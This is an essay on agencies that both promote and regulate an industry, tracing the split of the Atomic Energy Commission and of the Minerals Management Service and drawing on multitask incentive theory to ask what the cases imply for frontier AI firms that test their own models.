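# Separating the promoter from the regulator: the breakups of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service, and what they imply for AI firms

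## Why is it a problem when one body promotes an industry and judges its safety?

Governments sometimes give one agency a dual mandate to promote an industry and keep it safe. The promotional role is a duty to make an industry or product grow, or at least a strong interest in doing so. The United States has twice broken up an energy agency over a dual mandate. Both times, officials chose structural separation, which means moving the two roles into different organisations and goes further than giving them to different staff inside one.

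The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was broken up first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it responsible for nuclear weapons, for developing civilian nuclear power and for regulating that power's safety, according to *Governing Legislation*, a legal guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. During the 1960s more and more critics charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too lax, though no single accident led to the breakup. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should develop and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11 of that year. The government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025) record that the NRC opened on January 19, 1975, alongside the Energy Research and Development Administration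 (ERDA), which took over the development work and became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil and gas companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's mineral revenue, about $13 billion a year by 2010. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, started a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the division of what he called MMS's "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). The revenue staff became the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) in October 2010, according to the Interior Department's *The BSEE and BOEM Separation* (2011). A year later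 the rest of MMS was split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

That second split lasted less than fifteen years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which reunites BOEM and BSEE but keeps the revenue office separate. Burgum argues that reviews of the spill mainly blamed the companies, not how MMS was organised. Democrats and environmentalists object that the merger reverses key reforms, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Nuclear regulation is also changing. According to Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC*, the NRC's mandate and its relations with the executive branch changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in four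 decades.

Private AI firms raise the same question. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, makes money by releasing them. The same company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and often it also wrote the policy that sets the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. This is a form of self-regulation, in which whoever builds or operates a hazardous thing also decides whether it is safe enough. No law requires these firms to promote AI, but investors and customers give them enough reason to do so. Whether the lessons of the two energy agencies apply to these firms depends on how a dual mandate causes harm.

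### Why effort drifts to the visible task

In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) argues that an agency with two goals can neglect one even if nobody there takes bribes and everybody sincerely wants both. The agency will neglect the goal that is harder to measure if the goals compete, so that work on one makes the other harder to achieve, and if outsiders can measure one much more easily than the other. Congress must also be unsure of the agency's good faith, but it usually is, which is why it judges agencies by results at all.

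Biber took the argument from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, which uses schoolteachers as an example. If a school pays its teachers by test scores, they may work harder, but at whatever the test measures, and their students' curiosity and writing will suffer. Critics of such schemes said a flat salary would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to show when the critics are right.

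In their model an employer pays a worker who divides attention between tasks. The employer can measure the results of task 1, with some error, and cannot measure the results of task 2 at all. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on the measured output. Attention comes from one pool, so each hour on task 1 makes an hour on task 2 more burdensome. The worker adds hours to task 1 until the burden of the last one equals the bonus it earns, and gives task 2 only what he or she would have given it unpaid. For the employer, the best bonus rate is then

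α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more attention to tasks 1 and 2. The C terms describe how quickly the worker's burden rises, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the worker drops for each extra unit of task 1. The numerator is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. The denominator reduces the bonus further if measurement is noisy (σ²) or the worker dislikes risk (r). When task 2 matters enough, the numerator falls to zero or below, and the employer's best choice is to pay no bonus for task 1, even if its output is useful.

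The model assumes that workers like working up to a point, not that they are lazy. On a flat wage they will divide their time as the employer asks, but the bonus leads them to divide it differently.

Safety officials are not paid by the permit, but they do have incentives, although Biber grants that these are much blunter in government than in business. Congress can summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cut the agency's budget or shrink its jurisdiction, and a president can dismiss appointees. Officials can more easily show Congress and the president the tracts they leased and the reactors they licensed than the accidents they prevented.

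### An invented permit office

A made-up example shows how strong the pull can be. A permit office has 100 staff hours, enough to issue ten permits after quick reviews of 10 hours each or five after thorough reviews of 20 hours each. Each permit earns the office 1 point with its superiors. A thorough review catches every serious fault, while a quick one misses a serious fault once in 200 permits. Ten quick reviews let through an average of 10/200 = 0.05 serious faults.

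If the office loses 50 points for a missed fault, it scores 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 for ten quick reviews and 5 for five thorough ones. The two scores are equal when the penalty is 100 points, and thorough reviews score higher only when it is larger.

| How superiors score the office | Ten quick reviews | Five thorough reviews | No permits at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per permit, faults ignored | 10 | 5 | 0 |
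| 1 point per permit, 50 off per missed fault | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 point per permit, 100 off per missed fault | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 point per permit, 200 off per missed fault | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing per permit, 50 off per missed fault | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The 50 points measure only the damage to the office, and the damage to everyone else may be far greater. Suppose a missed fault does 1,000 points of damage to the public. Ten quick reviews carry about a one-in-twenty chance of missing a fault, which is an average loss of 50 points. They are then worth 10 − 50 = −40 to the public, while five thorough reviews are worth 5, yet the office still does better by hurrying. Experience corrects this slowly, if at all, because the hurried office misses nothing in about nineteen batches out of twenty, and its superiors see twice as many permits with the same clean record. By the time a fault surfaces, the people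 who signed the permit may have left.

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite error. A regulator whose superiors count only faults gains nothing by approving a plant. It scores zero whether it reviews thoroughly or issues no permits, and if even thorough reviews sometimes miss a fault, it scores best by refusing everyone. Other people bear the loss when a plant isn't built. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that workers who own their equipment can make a similar error. Without a strong reward for output, they may use the equipment too cautiously and spend too much time maintaining it.

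Their remedy for the overcautious owner is a stronger reward for output. They propose redesigning jobs to counter the neglect of hard-to-measure work. Each task should have one person responsible for it, and the employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job with strong rewards and the hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak rewards. A promotional agency with production targets and a separate safety agency without them look much like this arrangement.

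But Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that speed and attention to detail may be inseparable parts of the same work, which is a real concern for permits. Even after structural separation frees safety staff from leasing targets, Congress or a minister could still judge the new safety agency by how quickly it answers applicants. Its staff would then face the same choice between ten quick reviews and five thorough ones.

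Separating two roles can also sacrifice the benefits of combining them. The policy scholar Carrigan points out in *Structured to Fail?* that two goals may conflict even when the tasks that serve them help each other. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, both sets monetary policy and supervises banks. Ben Bernanke, its chair in 2010, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, were among those who defended this double role before Congress that year. Supporters argued that examiners' close contact with banks gave the Fed useful information for monetary policy. Carrigan finds that regulators with other large duties generally perform worse than single-purpose agencies, but that splitting them up can make matters even worse.

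Apart from any problem of measurement, a dual mandate can do damage through what public administration scholars call goal ambiguity, which is uncertainty among an agency's staff about which of its goals comes first. Staff in the permit office know exactly what is rewarded, but when staff are unsure, two reviewers may treat the same application differently, and both lose time working out what their superiors want. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) gives the example of the old Immigration and Naturalization Service, where morale was low and staff had to remove illegal immigrants while also easing the entry of foreign farm workers. A clear ranking of goals may address this problem as well as a breakup would. Carrigan and Poole write that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, coped with the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s largely because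 it put the solvency of its insurance fund first. However, ranking the goals does not make prevented accidents any easier to count.

### Degrees of separation

Reformers can separate the two roles to very different degrees. A good way to compare the options is to ask who has the final say when the promoters want a project and the safety staff oppose it.

When one body gives promotion and safety to separate staff, its head still answers for both goals and decides between them. MMS had already partly separated its staff before the spill. It put its revenue collectors under one associate director and its offshore staff under another, and Carrigan and Poole note that only a few senior officials dealt with both. Different offices, professions or computer systems can also separate staff. Such divisions, or "silos", cost little, and an agency's head can often create them without a new law.

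Putting promotion and safety in separate bureaus under one minister moves the decision between them up a level. In 2010, Secretary Salazar's Interior Department announced an "independent agency" to police offshore drilling, but the same announcement put the leasing and safety bureaus under a single assistant secretary and the revenue office under a different one. Each bureau had its own director and mission, but the assistant secretary above them was still responsible for both leasing and safety. The split was also made by a secretary's order, so a later secretary could undo most of it with another.

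An independent agency has no such common superior below the president and Congress. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with five members and no task except regulation. Carrigan and Poole list the usual legal supports for independence as protection from dismissal without good cause, a board instead of a single head, fixed terms, a balance of parties, and income that does not depend on yearly appropriations. Many scholars think funding matters most, since politicians who control an agency's budget keep some control over the agency. For this reason, Carrigan and Poole treat independence as a matter of degree, whatever the statute provides. They also note that independence gives voters less control over officials, because their representatives cannot easily direct them.

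However, an independent body cannot stop a project if its only power is to comment. Biber calls this the "agency as lobbyist", a label from the legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, and contrasts it with the "agency as regulator", which can block another agency's decision. The Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to being a regulator under the Endangered Species Act, because other agencies must consult it before they act in ways that might wipe out a species, and private citizens can sue to enforce that duty. Biber expects the power to block decisions to change behaviour more than advice does, but also to require more litigation or more of the enforcer's time. The NRC is independent and has the power to block, since nobody may run a commercial reactor without its licence.

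### What separation leaves untreated

A regulator may inspect too little and approve too much because it also has to promote the industry. Several other problems produce the same failures, and splitting up the agency does not by itself fix those problems.

Bribery is the simplest problem. An inspector who takes money from a drilling company knows what the job requires and chooses not to do it. Moving that inspector to an agency with a single mission doesn't make the company less likely to offer a bribe or the inspector less tempted to accept it, though audits and prosecutions might.

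A regulator is captured when it habitually serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without money changing hands, even to an agency whose only task is safety. Carrigan and Poole observe that independence shields a regulator from politicians whom the industry has already won over, but may also leave it more exposed to the industry's direct approaches. Mission conflict has a different source. The hurried permit office is responding to its own superiors, and would hurry just as much if its staff had never met anyone from the industry.

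Lack of staff is harder to tell apart from mission conflict, as the permit office example shows. Suppose that only ten applications are waiting and the office gets 200 hours instead of 100. Its staff can review all ten thoroughly and score 10, against 7.5 for hurrying, so the conflict disappears without any reorganisation. If reformers instead create a separate safety agency with the original 100 hours, it can review only five applications properly while the other five applicants wait and complain to Congress. Making an agency independent does not prevent such shortages. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, is independent, yet Carrigan and Poole cite scholars who argue that presidents and Congress left it too short of money to do its work.

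Finally, an agency may neglect safety because Congress or the president wants it to. Biber considers this possibility for the Forest Service, which had legal duties to wildlife as well as to timber production, while members of Congress used the yearly budget to ask for more timber. On that reading, the agency was following instructions. Biber replies that Congress has often been unhappy with the balance its agencies struck and has tried to change it, which is a fair answer for those cases. But where Congress or a president does prefer speed to safety, they keep their powers over budgets, hearings and appointments after a breakup, and can use them on the new safety agency as they did on the old one.

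## How did promoting nuclear power affect the Atomic Energy Commission's safety decisions?

Congress set up the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly and made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating commercial nuclear power, in addition to its weapons work. The Act required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Officials wanted quick progress more because of the Cold War than because of any shortage of electricity. They feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead in peaceful nuclear power.

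Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that the three functions proved incompatible within a single agency. Both were historians at the NRC, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, so they perhaps had some reason to think well of the regulatory staff, but they still judge the agency as a whole harshly. The records of a 1956 construction permit and of the response to some failed cooling tests in 1971 are detailed enough to test their judgment.

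The commissioners wanted private companies to build the first power reactors. In January 1955 they offered research in government laboratories, subsidies and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. Few utilities were eager, because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal plants and promised no quick profit. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional panel that oversaw the AEC, thought the programme was too slow. In 1956 two of its Democrats introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The bill failed narrowly, but the threat made the commissioners anxious to show that industry was making progress. They also worried about discouraging industry. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

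### The Fermi permit

A company needed a construction permit from the AEC to build a reactor and, once it was built, an operating licence to run it. For the permit, the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose an undue risk at its site. The two-step process let construction begin before engineers had answered every safety question. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts on reactor technology, each reviewed the application and advised the five commissioners, who decided whether to approve it.

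In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant, a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder converts a common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can, and it may produce more fuel than it uses. The coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it meets air or water.

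Nobody had run a breeder reactor close to this size. The AEC's experimental breeder in Idaho produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity, and the company planned to produce 100. In November 1955, part of the Idaho reactor's core had melted during an experiment. A reactor is easier to control if the chain reaction slows down as the core heats up. In the Idaho reactor it sometimes sped up instead, and nobody had firmly established why.

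*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reconstructs the next two months from the AEC's records. On June 6 the ACRS wrote to the AEC's general manager that it knew of no facts or calculations showing the reactor would be unsafe, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee doubted that experiments could settle the matter by the company's planned starting date unless the AEC expanded its research. Some members wanted a full prototype at a remote site first.

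On June 28 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, testified before a House appropriations subcommittee, where Representative Clarence Cannon accused the company of not really intending to build. Strauss replied that it would break ground on August 8 and that he had been invited to the ceremony and intended to go. The AEC had not yet ruled on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was asking the same subcommittee for more research money, read the ACRS's conclusions into the record. He also took them to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee.

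Anderson asked for the whole report. The AEC sent it with a request that the committee keep it confidential, and the committee sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, heard about the report from Anderson and also asked for a copy. The AEC refused and offered him the public parts of the application and a meeting about safety instead. Officials argued that advisers would be less candid if their advice became public. The AEC released the report in October, two months after the decision it concerned.

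By then the company had promised to carry out many of the experiments that the ACRS wanted. The AEC's staff agreed that the existing evidence was insufficient, but they expected research to fill the gap before anyone had to decide on an operating licence. At the beginning of August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting and the fifth commissioner ill. They added the word "conditional" to the permit at Commissioner Harold Vance's urging. Vance acknowledged that the AEC would "not ordinarily issue a construction permit" before it was convinced that the plant met reasonable safety requirements, but said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program". Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, but the other three refused.

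Vance's statement is the most damaging evidence in the case because it shows a commissioner knowingly relaxing the usual standard and giving the programme's importance as a reason. Strauss's plan to attend the ceremony is weaker evidence, since it shows that he took approval for granted, but he may have thought the application deserved it.

The majority had some grounds for its decision. The permit did not allow anyone to operate the reactor. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineer who led the ACRS's work on the application, had written that the committee's job was to be as cautious as possible. He thought the commissioners should decide how much risk to accept, given the project's national importance. After the vote, the ACRS's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to further research.

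The problem with this defence is that a construction permit makes the later decision on whether to let the plant operate harder. Strauss testified in June that the company had spent $8 million of its own money before it had permission to build, and it would have to pay for construction before it could ask for permission to operate. The officials who would then have to consider refusing were the ones who had wanted the plant. Walker and Wellock observe that AEC officials found it easier to assume that somebody would answer the safety questions than that somebody would build the reactors. Biber's argument about measurable goals fits this case, because Strauss could show Congress a groundbreaking but had no comparable way to show it the benefit of waiting for another experiment.

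### Why Congress did not split the agency in 1957

Anderson ordered the Joint Committee's staff to study whether the AEC should publish its safety reports, hold more public hearings and give up either promotion or regulation. The AEC opposed complete separation. Its chief regulator, Harold Price, and its general counsel, William Mitchell, argued that a separate agency could not recruit good people. Few scientists and engineers understood reactors, and Price and Mitchell expected the best of them to avoid an agency that only regulated, because they would lose touch with research. They also argued that the regulators would lose daily access to the AEC's physicists, chemists and metallurgists.

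The committee's staff accepted this. They advised against separate agencies mainly because qualified people were hard to hire for purely regulatory work. David Toll, the lawyer who wrote the study, treated this objection as temporary and suggested it would weaken once companies were producing nuclear power commercially.

The objection was reasonable in 1957, when the government and its contractors had most of the country's experience with reactors. But it relied on the AEC's development side sharing its expertise when the regulators needed it. The cooling controversy later showed that this depended on the priorities of the people who controlled the laboratories.

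Congress chose smaller reforms. In 1957 it made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor and publish its reports, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked all three changes. Senator Clinton Anderson got them passed by attaching them to the Price-Anderson Act, which offered reactor owners $500 million of government accident insurance on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The AEC accepted the tighter safety procedures because it considered the insurance essential to the industry's growth.

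### Separation inside the AEC

The AEC set up a regulatory staff shortly after the 1954 Act. At first its head reported to the general manager, who also oversaw reactor development. Commissioner Loren Olson thought it unwise for officials with promotional duties to supervise regulators. In March 1961, after a study led by Olson, the commissioners made Price director of regulation, reporting directly to them. Mazuzan and Walker write that the commissioners also expected Congress to impose a less welcome reorganisation if they did nothing. That same month, two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, published a study calling for complete separation. Asked about it at a press conference, President Kennedy said he thought there was already a fair balance between development and regulation.

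Other barriers followed. From 1962, three-member licensing boards conducted the hearings on new plants, and technical experts from outside the agency held a majority on each board. The AEC also restricted private conversations between its staff and the commissioners about pending cases. In 1963 the regulatory staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters, although the immediate reason was a lack of space at headquarters.

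These changes protected individual licensing cases better than they protected the regulatory programme. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes a small regulatory staff with low standing, which had 339 people in 1964 and 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Officials elsewhere in the agency worried that zealous regulators might interfere with their programmes and, according to Walker, saw some advantage in keeping the regulatory staff "isolated, limited in size, and overburdened with work".

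After the 1961 reform, the same five commissioners still had the final say on both promotion and safety. The Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main goal was to build a commercial breeder reactor, still controlled the money for safety research, so Price's staff could ask for experiments but could not order or pay for them.

### The core cooling tests

Until the mid-1960s the AEC treated the containment building, the heavy structure around a reactor, as the final barrier that would keep radioactive material inside if the core melted. But utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and many of the new designs were four or five times as powerful as any reactor then running. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a pipe broke and a large reactor lost its cooling water, this heat could melt the core, and in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged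 that the molten fuel might then breach the containment. Protecting the public now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which is supposed to flood the core with water after such a break.

Nobody had tested one of these systems in a realistic accident. The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho, called LOFT (for "loss of fluid tests"), in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. The planned start of its main nuclear experiments slipped from 1971 to late 1974.

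The AEC's spending on safety research for the light-water reactors that utilities were building, which are cooled by ordinary water, fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Meanwhile, Milton Shaw, who ran the development division, was increasing safety research on the breeder, which received $7 million in fiscal year 1970. The White House was holding down budgets during the Vietnam War, so Shaw had to choose between the two, and both the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted the breeder quickly.

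Walker finds that LOFT's own funding rose gradually, and that tight budgets were perhaps not even the main cause of its delays. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the work badly, the AEC changed the purpose of the tests in 1967, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards for the equipment. Walker's account is fuller than the one he wrote with Wellock, which says that the AEC diverted money from the project. Tight budgets did more obvious damage to other light-water experiments. Researchers had to suspend or abandon several of them, and the contractor in Idaho laid off staff.

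In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90 per cent of the emergency coolant from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break.

The model did not closely resemble a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial plant. It had only one coolant loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so emergency water could run out of the break when it might have reached a real core by another route. The tests therefore could not show that the cooling system in an actual plant would fail. But the researchers' calculations had not predicted the result, and engineers were using similar methods to predict how real emergency systems would perform.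 One scientist who worked on the tests said he and his colleagues felt fairly sure that they could flood a real core, but could not say how large the margin of safety was.

Price took the results seriously. In March 1971 he told the ACRS that his staff were no longer certain they could vouch for the emergency cooling in several plants awaiting permits or licences. He gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former chairman of the ACRS. Hanauer soon learned that researchers had taken the test model apart to build a better one, and that there was no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people working on LOFT support in Idaho were about to lose their jobs.

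For the first time, Seaborg asked the White House budget office for more money for light-water safety research. But while the task force worked, the AEC tried to keep the test results from the public. It even withheld information from the Joint Committee, which by law it had to keep "fully and currently informed". The news would have come at a bad time, because utilities were short of generating capacity and wanted faster licensing, opponents were contesting several new plants, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor.

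The commissioners decided to issue "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling systems before the task force had finished its study, and Price presented them to the press on June 19, 1971. The criteria effectively limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities might have to run their plants at lower power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, called them vague and meaningless in practice. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts, though they expressed them less strongly.

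The AEC then held public hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The hearings exposed disagreements among the agency's own experts about the value of the interim criteria, and newspapers reported the disputes on their front pages. The final rule made what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions to the criteria.

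The AEC's desire to protect the breeder reactor and avoid licensing delays clearly affected which research it paid for and what it told the public. It is less clear that the agency set the wrong technical requirements. The long hearings changed the criteria only modestly. This is evidence in the AEC's favour, but only weak evidence, because the AEC also wrote the final rule.

Not all the pressure to hurry came from the AEC's dual mandate, either. The Joint Committee was complaining about slow licensing, and it could have made the same complaint to an agency that only regulated. Even Price, who headed the separated regulatory staff, wanted no public discussion of the tests until his task force had reported. He had dozens of applications waiting behind the ones already affected.

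### The case for the regulatory staff

The AEC's regulators showed some independence from the industry. They assumed the worst probable conditions when they judged how an accident might damage a plant's safety systems, and they required several layers of backup equipment. When reactor manufacturers insisted in 1968 that their designs needed no more major research, the staff disagreed. They also opposed building reactors in cities until they had better evidence that the safety systems would work. One utility executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition.

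The AEC's record on radiation is also fairly good. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that the agency allowed in liquids, and less than 1 per cent of what it allowed in gases. In June 1971 the agency nevertheless proposed design objectives that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, despite protests from the industry. It did so partly to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal.

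The AEC's role in promoting nuclear power seems to have influenced how it handled waste heat. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish, and several members of Congress wanted the AEC to regulate it. The agency replied that the 1954 Act gave it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills that would have given it that authority unless Congress placed the same requirements on fossil fuel plants, because it feared that nuclear power would otherwise become less competitive. That may have been a fair concern for energy policy, but an agency responsible only for safety would seem to have had little reason to raise it.

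Overwork, rather than a wish to promote nuclear power, explains some of the AEC's failings. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had more than four times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year to more than eighteen months, which suggests that reviewers did not simply approve applications without scrutiny. The new plants were also harder to assess because they were much larger than any that had operated before.

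Still, the staff shortage was partly connected to the dual mandate. Qualified people were scarce, and the surge in reactor orders surprised nearly everyone, but Walker also sees the small regulatory staff as a reflection of the agency's interests and priorities. Because the agency welcomed new orders, it had less reason to ask whether it employed enough people to review them.

By the summer of 1971 the AEC was losing the public's confidence. In July a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had read its duties under a new environmental law so narrowly that it made a mockery of the law. Seaborg resigned as chairman that month, and his successor, James Schlesinger, persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. In October Schlesinger told an industry meeting not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". No earlier chairman had said anything like it, and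 the change came from a new appointment rather than a reorganisation.

The AEC failed to regain trust as the cooling hearings dragged on. In 1972 it was embarrassed again over a salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, where it had announced plans to bury nuclear waste without first studying the geology thoroughly. The state's geologist had objected, and his concerns proved well founded. Critics increasingly blamed such failures on the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator, which one compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. By the time Congress divided the agency in 1974, the industry was also complaining that the AEC took too long to license its plants.

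## What did the 1974 split change, and did the new regulator behave differently?

The NRC now says it was founded in response to critics who saw the AEC's dual mandate as a conflict of interest. Officials in 1974 gave that reason too, but they listed it second. On October 10, the day before President Ford signed the bill, his budget director, Roy Ash, summarised it in a memo, which is in the White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). Ash began with the country's energy problems. He wrote that the bill would bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency, separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, and create a council to coordinate energy policy. He called the separation "a reform long sought by many groups".

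The bill grew out of plans for energy research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, traced it to a Department of Natural Resources that President Nixon proposed in 1971. That department would have taken over the AEC's research policy and funding but left the agency otherwise intact, with the same commissioners responsible for both promotion and safety. In June 1973 Nixon instead proposed ERDA, an agency for research on every kind of energy, to be built mainly from the AEC's staff and laboratories. A separate commission would license reactors. Nixon's plan to break up the AEC for the sake of energy research gave Congress a convenient occasion to settle the older complaint about the agency's dual mandate.

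The Arab oil embargo made the matter urgent. In November 1973 Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider the research agency separately from his other reorganisation plans, so that it could pass quickly. According to Walker and Wellock, he also asked for a separate regulator that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably speed up licensing. Critics of nuclear power wanted the same agency because they expected it to be stricter, so both camps could support the bill.

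Even the AEC recommended that Ford sign the bill. Its officials had argued in 1957 that a separate regulator could not recruit good people, because so few engineers understood reactors. By 1974 that objection had weakened, much as David Toll had predicted when he studied the question for Congress. Utilities had 43 reactors, which produced 6 per cent of the country's electricity, and the AEC was forecasting 1,000 reactors by 2000.

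### What each agency received

About 6,320 of the AEC's employees went to ERDA and about 1,970 to the NRC. Ash estimated that ERDA would have $4,193 million to spend in fiscal year 1975 and the NRC about $140 million. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance between promotion and safety, because ERDA also made nuclear weapons and paid for research on coal, solar power and conservation. Some senators worried that ERDA would still favour nuclear power because most of its staff came from the AEC, so Congress made nuclear energy the job of only one of ERDA's six assistant administrators.

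As passed, the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* has the president appoint the NRC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but chooses which commissioner is chairman and can change that choice at any time. Each commissioner has one vote and full access to the agency's information. Those rights would have mattered to Thomas Murray, the lone dissenter on the Fermi permit, mainly because none of his colleagues would have had a reactor programme to look after.

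| Responsibility | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision on reactor licences | AEC commissioners, who also oversaw development | NRC commissioners |
| Developing new reactors | AEC | ERDA |
| Choosing and paying for research to support licensing | AEC's development side | NRC |
| Running the national laboratories | AEC | ERDA |
| Making nuclear weapons | AEC | ERDA |

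Giving the regulator its own research office was perhaps the most important change after the change in who decided on licences. Nixon's bill would have left the new regulators dependent on ERDA's staff and outside contractors for safety research, much as the AEC's regulators had depended on its development side. The Senate committee thought they needed their own research staff "to complete the separation of nuclear regulation from development". The final Act gave the NRC a research office that could carry out or commission any work the commissioners judged necessary for regulation. ERDA had to supply laboratory services at the NRC's expense and give NRC staff information and access. Under these rules, the regulators could have paid to rebuild the dismantled cooling experiment for which the AEC's regulators had learned in 1971 that there was no money.

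The budget office expected safety research to take $53 million of the NRC's first operating budget of about $125 million. But the AEC's safety research office consisted of 54 managers who oversaw experiments run by contractors, mostly in AEC facilities, and those facilities went to ERDA, the promotional agency. The NRC could now choose its research questions, but it still needed ERDA's facilities and contractors to answer many of them.

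The NRC's authority over ERDA was also limited. It could license ERDA's breeder demonstration reactors, other new demonstration reactors that supplied power to a utility or tested a design's commercial prospects, and some storage facilities for high-level waste. ERDA remained responsible for safety at most of its sites. Congress kept control of the NRC's budget by requiring annual authorisation.

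Congress even gave the new regulator a job that looked somewhat like promotion. The NRC had to survey the country for places where utilities could cluster reactors and fuel plants, and it could adopt policies to encourage them to build there. The task may have had a safety purpose, since clustered plants might have been easier to guard, but it also involved the NRC in planning the industry's growth.

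The Act also strengthened safety through reporting duties. Directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies had to report serious defects and violations immediately, and faced fines for knowingly failing to. The NRC had to report significant safety incidents to Congress every quarter and publish the basic facts of each one within fifteen days. Congress could have imposed these duties without splitting the AEC, so any good they did is not evidence for the split.

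The people and rules changed much less than the organisation did. The AEC's regulators moved to the NRC, and the AEC's licences, permits and regulations stayed in force. William Anders, an AEC commissioner, became the NRC's first chairman. The split removed the commissioners' duty to develop reactors, but it could not by itself change what their staff had come to regard as normal over thousands of decisions under the AEC.

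### The first four years

Two months after the NRC opened, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two affected reactors. It drew attention to the danger that a single event could disable several backup systems at once.

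Much of the NRC commissioners' early work concerned theft and terrorism. An internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulatory staff gave more attention to reactor safety. Two safety tasks were in conflict, and the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power wasn't involved. Congress responded by giving the protection of nuclear materials its own office inside the NRC.

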